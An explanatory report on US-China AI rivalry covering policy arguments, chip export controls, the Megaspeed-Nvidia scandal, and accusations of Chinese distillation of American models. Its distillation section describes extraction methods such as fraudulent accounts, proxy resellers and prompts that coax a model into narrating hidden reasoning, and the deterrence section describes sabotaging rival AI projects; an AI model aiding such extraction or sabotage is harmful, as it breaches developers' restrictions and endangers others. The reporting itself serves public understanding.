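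Some people who don't sell chips share part of this worry. Mike Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, told The Washington Times that controls push Chinese engineers to look for other approaches. Ding thinks controls may speed up China's independence in advanced chips, a drawback that matters more if AI takes ten years or longer to affect national power. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls began. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imported chips would slow the drive for self-sufficiency.

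This dispute is partly about what "ahead" means. Anthropic names four fronts in the competition: the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability. Selling chips to Chinese developers helps the United States in distribution but also helps China build better models. Anthropic considers the models the most important front, while Huang gives more weight to distribution. The premises they share don't determine which of them is right.

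### Karp and the duty to the military

Alex Karp is less concerned with laws and exports than with what engineers choose to work on. He runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, he argues that the software industry owes its success to the United States and is obliged to help defend the country. Aschenbrenner also wrote that American laboratories have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies. By this reasoning, a developer that refuses military work weakens the country even if its products are harmless.

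In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that this kind of talk lowers standards. They say developers use an arms race with China to justify putting unreliable models into military systems without the risk limits that Americans set for nuclear technology during the Cold War. As an example of a better approach, they point to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later founded modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. He believed that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that hasty adoption could leave the United States worse off against China if the models fail in use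 or an adversary exploits their flaws. Karp could accept much of this, because they mainly object to how the military adopts AI, while his book is about whether engineers should help at all.

### Deterrence in place of victory

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 commission, later helped write a proposal that starts from similar premises but rejects the attempt to win outright. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper responds in part to the U.S.-China commission, whose top recommendation to Congress in 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that China could watch such a project by satellite and would respond before it succeeded.

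Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to build superintelligence could lose control of the system, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and possibly gain the power to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

Rival states also have the means to stop such a project, which Hendrycks and his co-authors list in order of escalation. Spies find out what the project is doing. Insiders or hackers then secretly corrupt its data or its model, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that fails, the rivals can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. The state under attack has few good defences.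 Nobody can yet protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one can take three to five times as long to build and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that foresees these attacks has little reason to start the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in this position and need only a shared understanding of it, not a treaty.

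To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make the escalation ladder known, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that a rival does not attack a data centre that only serves consumers. They also want to track AI chips as closely as enriched uranium, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. This contradicts Andreessen's view that AI is too easy to copy for anyone to control. Tracking chips is plausible because, unlike code, they are physical objects that come from a few factories.

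Aschenbrenner had noticed the same temptation to attack, but hoped an American offer would remove it once China knew it could not win. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the attack to come before then. They also fear that a race could make officials so desperate not to lose that they would accept a greater than 10% chance of losing control of their AI. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

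Sabotage can start the war it is meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Better laboratory security, Aschenbrenner's top priority, would thus weaken the milder forms of deterrence. A rival would also struggle to tell when ordinary commercial development had become a bid for dominance, because companies train new models all the time. If MAIM describes the world correctly, an American developer can provoke a foreign attack by being too ambitious, so its plans become a security matter even when it is loyal and careful.

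### What companies told officials and voters

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examined the large companies' submissions. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws might undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google said that policy would decide a global competition, and asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic warned that developers might have to move abroad if they could not get enough energy, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. Amazon said that open markets served national security best.

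Abiri calls the idea behind this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down, and the extra speed brings more security than the rules would have. He rejects all three assumptions. The submissions do show companies citing China to support requests that would also have helped their business. But Abiri's label fits some of them better than others, because by his own account Anthropic and OpenAI also emphasised cooperation with government on security, including through federal agencies that could assess powerful models quickly.

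OpenAI's later conduct suggests that its requests were only loosely linked to China. In May 2026 it joined Anthropic in supporting an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI laboratories, Axios reported. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said that similar laws in several large states would amount to a national standard. That same week he suggested a global system for governing AI that China might join. OpenAI consistently wanted a single set of rules. It described state laws as a danger to national security while it hoped to get those rules from Washington, then supported the Illinois bill once the states began to agree with one another.

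The industry has also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend without limit. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants one federal framework in place of state laws and raised more than $125 million in 2025. Its donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network that favours stricter rules, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), though the AI companies say the groups are independent of them.

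The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing the candidate Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature, lost in June. These figures are from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

China's role here is mostly indirect. Fox News reported that Leading the Future opposes candidates who want more guardrails, and that critics say such guardrails could cede growth to China. The ads that reporters have quoted are about other things. One praised a Republican in Donald Trump's words, and another praised a Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online campaigns and opened with one candidate who "fought back against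 MAGA" and another whom an ad called a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future also attacked Bores for working at Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale backs the group, according to Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* (2026).

The few advertisements quoted suggest that the China argument is meant more for officials than for voters, though they can't prove how the groups campaign as a whole. Voters may be hard to persuade with any argument in favour of AI. In a University of Pennsylvania poll that Axios cited, only 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years.

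### Who gains from the argument

Every speaker here would profit from the policy he recommends. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which would bear the cost of regulation. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Huang sells chips, and Karp sells software to the armed forces. Wang's company was doing business with the Pentagon when he co-wrote a strategy that recommends AI-enabled weapons.

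Ding makes this charge most strongly against Anthropic. In ChinAI he questioned whether a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books was the right one to complain about copying. He also suggested that Anthropic's paper had met little criticism because many people qualified to criticise it worked for the company or hoped to.

A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Huang would want to sell to China whether or not export controls had strengthened Huawei, so his motive is not evidence either way. People with a financial interest also know things that outsiders do not. Mulligan's story about DeepSeek is more credible because it embarrassed OpenAI, which had misjudged its own lead, although it also helped the company, which was seeking closer ties with the government.

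The speakers' interests conflict on chips and regulation. Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales and protect Anthropic, so each company has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case. Nobody in the group has a similar reason to question the first premise, that AI will decide the balance of power, because investors, developers, chip makers and military contractors all benefit if governments believe it. That premise most needs testing by people outside the industry. Ding's work on how slowly earlier technologies spread is one test, though his reputation is also tied to the answer.

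## Chip export controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This policy follows more directly than any other American policy from the fear that China will take the lead in AI, and it has changed course more often than most. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by limiting which chips companies could ship to China. By November 2026 it was also limiting who could rent time on chips in Malaysia or Brazil. That month Nvidia, whose products the rules mostly concern, was involved in a national security scandal.

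### From chips to military power

Officials who support the controls argue that training a powerful model takes a great deal of compute, that compute comes from advanced chips, and that a country with better models will in time have better weapons and better hackers. Washington can hold back chips more easily than anything else in this sequence, because only a handful of companies make the best ones and nearly all of those companies depend on American designs, software or machines.

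The Commerce Department was linking computing power to weapons before language models became famous. In April 2021 it put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, a blacklist of parties that need a licence to receive listed American goods. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called supercomputing vital to "perhaps almost all" modern weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic weapons (Department of Commerce, 2021). In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a conference held by Eric Schmidt's think tank that American officials had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

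Nicholas Ganjei, a US attorney in Texas, said that whoever controls Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips will control AI, and that whoever controls AI "will control the future", according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*. An indictment in another case, described in Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*, cites China's 2030 goal and its wish to use AI to design and test weapons of mass destruction.

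Raimondo's claim is easier to defend, since weapons designers have long used supercomputers for simulation. Ganjei's claim holds only if every step of the argument does. It could fail if Chinese engineers get more out of fewer chips, as DeepSeek has, or if armies are slow to use better models.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. BIS also restricted exports of chip-making equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but much the same processing performance, and sold them to China legally.

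A year later BIS dropped the test of connection speed, which ended those sales. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, to fit under the new limits. This was lawful and good business, but it meant that the effect of the controls depended on whether officials had chosen the right thing to measure.

Ambiguity about rented chips also weakened the 2023 rule. BIS forbade the export of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not say whether this covered a Chinese company that only rented the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of American AI chips, according to a trade-law article in the National Law Review (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers, who could do remotely much of what they would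 have done with their own chips.

### The reversals of 2025

On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into tiers, extended licensing worldwide and limited how much compute most countries could import. It also restricted exports of the trained parameters of some powerful models. Trump's BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind or replace it for another 18 months.

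US policy on selling Nvidia's less advanced chips to China was equally unsettled. In April 2025 the administration required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 there, which stopped the trade. By August the administration had agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent fee, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption against such licences with case-by-case review.

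The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the controls. The H200 matches the H100 on BIS's measure of processing performance and has more memory, yet the H100 was still off limits when Trump made his announcement. At about the same time, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a $160 million scheme to smuggle both chips into China. A fee brings in revenue but does not reduce a chip's military value. The better defence is Huang's and Sacks's argument that American sales keep Chinese developers from turning to Huawei.

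That works only if China wants the chips, and PC Gamer noted reports that Beijing planned to limit H200 imports. In March 2026, Nvidia still excluded Chinese sales from its revenue forecast, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026).

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released a new rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Its announcement attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this attribution as a sign of a split between agencies. According to El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed*, Trump confirmed the split, saying that Bessent and Lutnick had disagreed over how firmly to close the loophole because one wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted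 a confrontation.

Under the main provision, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable.

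BIS expects a seller to find out how a data centre checks its own customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt. The seller's check also has to catch intermediaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary when an acceptable customer rents the chips but uses them to train or supply models for a Chinese company.

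A data centre that begins renting above the limit to a Chinese company after the chips are delivered needs its own licence, even if someone else imported them. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. The one general exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as an online shop's suggestions, and the exporter must report these to BIS.

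BIS also requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Sales to buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make the advanced chips they design, by giving the factories fewer ways to show that a chip is not meant for a data centre.

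The rule covers only data centres abroad, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. BIS may also lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, and that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, which Congress has not passed.

BIS now also says some of this renting was illegal all along. It interprets the 2023 rule to mean that chips were "for" a Chinese company if that company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it urges exporters who broke the rule to report themselves. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to object.

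### What the threshold allows

BIS set the limit on rented compute at 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), its usual measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length removes most of that advantage.

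Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

On 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, which gives the same result. The limit divided by this figure is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent out at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. The limit is 333 for Nvidia's newer B200 and 222 for its B300. Under the abandoned diffusion rule, a customer could have bought chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or roughly 1,700 H100s.

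DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same TPP as the H100. The run used 2,048 chips and took about two months. With 757 chips it would have taken about five months, leaving aside DeepSeek's earlier experiments and the difference in connection speed. The threshold would have slowed a run of that size without preventing it, but it is a much tighter limit on today's largest models, which take far more compute.

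A Chinese company might try to rent 700 chips in each of several data centres. BIS anticipated this by counting data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and workloads. A company that trained one model across several centres would probably be linking them, but it might not be if it used each centre for a separate job, such as answering customers' questions.

### Smuggling, rented chips and shortages

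Most of what the public knows about smuggling comes from criminal charges. The Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration and says the cases involve billions of dollars' worth of chips. In the largest case described in detail, prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others in March 2026. They allege that the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. According to the FBI, the defendants forged documents and set out fake equipment for auditors to count. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the men had broken its policies. Jay Clayton, now director of national intelligence, announced the case as US attorney.

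Other cases are much smaller. The Florida defendants in the Fox Business report allegedly used a property company that did no property business to send about 400 A100s to China. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 2 million, a sixth of what a Chinese company can now rent abroad without anyone needing a licence. Charges are also a better measure of how much smuggling investigators have caught than of how much is taking place.

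Renting chips abroad has probably mattered at least as much as smuggling them, since a company that can lawfully rent chips in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has cited reports of Chinese developers training models on chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. There are no public figures on how much of China's AI development depends on rented chips, but the larger the share, the more the new rule will affect Chinese developers.

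Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese news outlet in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The smuggling is also evidence of a shortage, because buyers would not pay middlemen and risk losing the goods if domestic chips served them as well. So is the estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei's output is small. But in May the Commerce Department still put DeepSeek only months behind. The controls seem to have made compute scarcer and more expensive in China without opening a wide gap between the two countries' models.

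### Slowing China or building up Huawei

Huang repeated his case against the controls to House members on 1 December 2026. CBS News published his full statement in *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He said restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market" to grow in before it sells abroad. He compared AI chips to 5G phone networks, where in his view America had let China take the lead. He also accepted limits, saying America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

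The two sides therefore disagree mostly about older chips. Huang told the Senate two days later that American companies should be free to sell earlier generations abroad where the government permits it. Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, called this "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Her concern is that a chip that is old by American standards can still be better than anything China makes, and the H200 is an example.

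Beijing has reportedly limited imports of the H200. If China itself restricts American chips, Huawei will have a protected market even if Washington lifts its controls. But Chinese officials would have little need for such limits unless they expected imports to take customers from Huawei, which is what Huang says would happen. Selling older chips to China might therefore weaken Huawei if Beijing allowed the sales, but Beijing has a reason to block them.

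Both sides may also be right about different periods. Controls can deprive Chinese developers of compute this year and still guarantee Chinese chip makers customers for the next ten years. How much the benefit to chip makers matters depends on how soon AI affects national power, which Anthropic and Ding disagree about. Nobody can observe how Huawei would have fared without the controls, and, as Anthropic noted, Beijing was spending heavily on chips before they began. The evidence that Chinese developers are short of compute now is stronger than the evidence that the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance, though the controls very likely strengthened it.

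### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. It began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. The Chinese technology company Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer and lent it money through subsidiaries, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips*.

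The Commerce and Justice departments gave their account of the case in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents, with Singapore police, inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. (She is not related to Jensen Huang.) The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges against Alice Huang or the company, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* pointed out.

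Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing*. Officials can list a company without proving a crime in court. Bessent said that the Treasury had pushed for the listing for months but that Commerce had final authority. According to BIS, a committee chaired by Commerce can add a company by majority vote, with the Pentagon, the State and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury also voting.

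The central allegation, that Megaspeed passed chips on to China, remains unproven. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its review had found no diversion. Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal. Renting them to Alibaba in data centres abroad looked lawful at the time, but under BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule it might not have been if Alibaba used more than half of a data centre's compute.

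Reports about Nvidia's own conduct are also in dispute. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says Commerce had given permission. If so, the government let chips go to a company it was already investigating. Other reports, relayed in Notizie.it's *Megaspeed sotto indagine USA* (2026), claim that Commerce abruptly halted its inquiry in late 2025 after an email from Nvidia's top lawyer.

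The matter became a scandal because of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, which he has acknowledged. US officials say she was in contact with a Chinese spy agency. No court has tested this claim, the Chinese government dismisses it, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. He told House members that he had at times left his phone and other devices in a room with her but had no reason to think she had taken anything, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs with her and with an employee. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him and Vice President Vance called the board.

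Huang's account of smuggling changed within a week. On 1 December he acknowledged to House members that some American chips had been diverted to China, but according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, he did not specifically include Nvidia's. Two days later he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to server makers. He still maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that Megaspeed, as far as he knew, had diverted nothing.

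Lawmakers said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, contradicted Jensen Huang in closed-door testimony on 2 December. By their account, Teter said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's relations with the Chinese government, or at least "government relations" in China. Brian Mast concluded that Nvidia probably had the compliance controls of a video game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast is a politician judging evidence the public has not seen. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR that the company is not a target, and a department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

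The government's own conduct is under scrutiny too. The New York Times alleged that Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. It also reported that a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, will operate a Malaysian data centre expected to serve a large Chinese technology company. The joint statement praised his "excellent work" on Megaspeed. He is due to testify privately to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

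At the public hearing, Scott spoke of a race that America must win, but he directed his suspicion at an American company. "Can supposedly American companies be entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight?" he asked, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called Nvidia's actions "an ongoing threat to the United States". Treating Nvidia as a security problem changed what the two senators wanted the government to watch, but it did not require them to rank China any lower, because both still regarded China's use of the chips as the danger.

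Nvidia has offered to do some of the monitoring itself. It has appointed new compliance officials and plans to require customers to run software that reports where its chips are. Huang warned the senators that some customers and countries might refuse the software, and that Nvidia often cannot tell who is using a chip once it has passed through other companies. BIS now expects sellers to identify those users.

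## Chinese open models and the charge of theft from American labs

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its model R1 in January 2025, when Chinese developers had been working under the chip controls for more than two years. R1 works through a problem step by step before it answers, and it came out only months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek also made R1 open-weight, so people can use it for any purpose. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out that this includes cyberattacks.

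The reported price caused as much alarm as the quality. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million. It reached this figure by pricing the chip-hours of the final training run at $2 each:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek said its cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators treated it as the full cost of a frontier model. If they were right, American companies' advantage in chips and money was worth much less than Washington had assumed. Officials could conclude that export controls had failed, or that DeepSeek had had help. OpenAI suspected that the help had come from its own models, and it began raising concerns about distillation in private soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026).

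### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), discards the poor answers and trains a weaker model (the student) on the rest. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents for an article that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of compute because they can reuse an expensive query.

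The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers, and the developer uses the grades to guide further training. DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude in this way, according to Just Security. With either method, the developer still needs a good base model and plenty of compute, and the student usually ends up weaker than the teacher.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic also restricts access from China. A Chinese laboratory that wants millions of answers therefore has to hide its identity. In a joint advisory of September 2026, American security agencies said that companies open accounts under false details, use one account from many internet addresses, and buy access through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying data. They also use "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that pass on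 requests from places where the service is not sold. When an American company blocks one route, the software switches to another, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

A model's reasoning is often the most valuable thing to copy, and developers usually hide it from customers. The agencies described prompts that ask a model to imagine and narrate how it might have reached an answer it has already given. The student model can then learn from the method as well as the answer.

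### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer could reach in honest use. Just Security reported that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, which leaves only about three million for Moonshot and for DeepSeek, whose release had caused the original alarm.

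OpenAI took its complaint to Congress in the same month. In a memo to the House Select Committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*). It claimed DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and used disguised third-party routes to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

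The White House adopted the charge on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running coordinated campaigns with "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The methods he listed were proxy accounts and prompts that trick a model into revealing information, though Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes the campaigns as "cracking into" American networks.

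Kratsios conceded that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, but warned that they sell for less and that their makers can leave out the safeguards. He also expected the copiers' position to weaken as American companies got better at detecting them, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Semafor called the memorandum a serious escalation weeks before Trump's planned trip to Beijing, and noted that American companies had already begun sharing information about distillation attempts.

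The advisory of 8 September, from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), was much more specific. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and listed the models each had targeted. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also objected to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure because it excluded the cost of data obtained through distillation. The objection is fair as accounting, though DeepSeek had never presented that as its total cost.

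The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying that the government ordered them. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that they recommended better detection, shared intelligence and "targeted response changes" for American developers. Targeted response changes means quietly altering the answers that a suspected distiller receives. The Next Web objected that a customer under false suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

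### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. The agencies' advisory carries more weight because three of them signed it, but readers still have to trust their judgement about who was behind the accounts. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told the House China committee in April that R1 was produced by the first widely publicised distillation attack. He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. Nearly every developer uses external data, so this does not show that DeepSeek's came from OpenAI.

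The documents that Reuters collected are better public evidence because the people who wrote them had no reason to invent them. In April 2025, for instance, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used two OpenAI models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. Chinese developers do train on the output of American models, and some say so openly. But the documents do not establish that the companies used fraudulent accounts, or that their best models depend on such training.

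Whether any of this is theft is also unsettled. Reuters noted that distillation is not illegal, and breaking a supplier's terms of use is a breach of contract, which is not the same as theft. Commerce Department officials were more cautious in private than Kratsios had been in public. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told Chinese regulators only that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting on real theft but promised nothing specific.

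The most important disagreement is about how much of the narrowing gap distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. If distillation is the main cause, the gap should widen as American companies block it, as Kratsios predicts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October, including a limit on customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation. It is too early to see an effect.

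On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The same day, he told the Breitbart event that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. If Chinese developers mostly copy American models, they will struggle to overtake American labs, so the Dallas remark makes sense, but the danger he ranks first is then much less likely. If they do a good deal of their own work, they might get ahead, but distillation explains less of their progress.

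### The Chinese replies

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of tying the interests of individual companies to national security and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese developers. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance.

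The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic itself called it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The ministry also accused American companies of a double standard, claiming that they extensively distil Chinese models too. This argument is weaker because Chinese developers have published many of their models for others to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to train on theirs without permission. The charge of a double standard is stronger on copyright. CyberScoop pointed out that the American companies now complaining of extraction face lawsuits from artists, authors and news organisations over their own training data.

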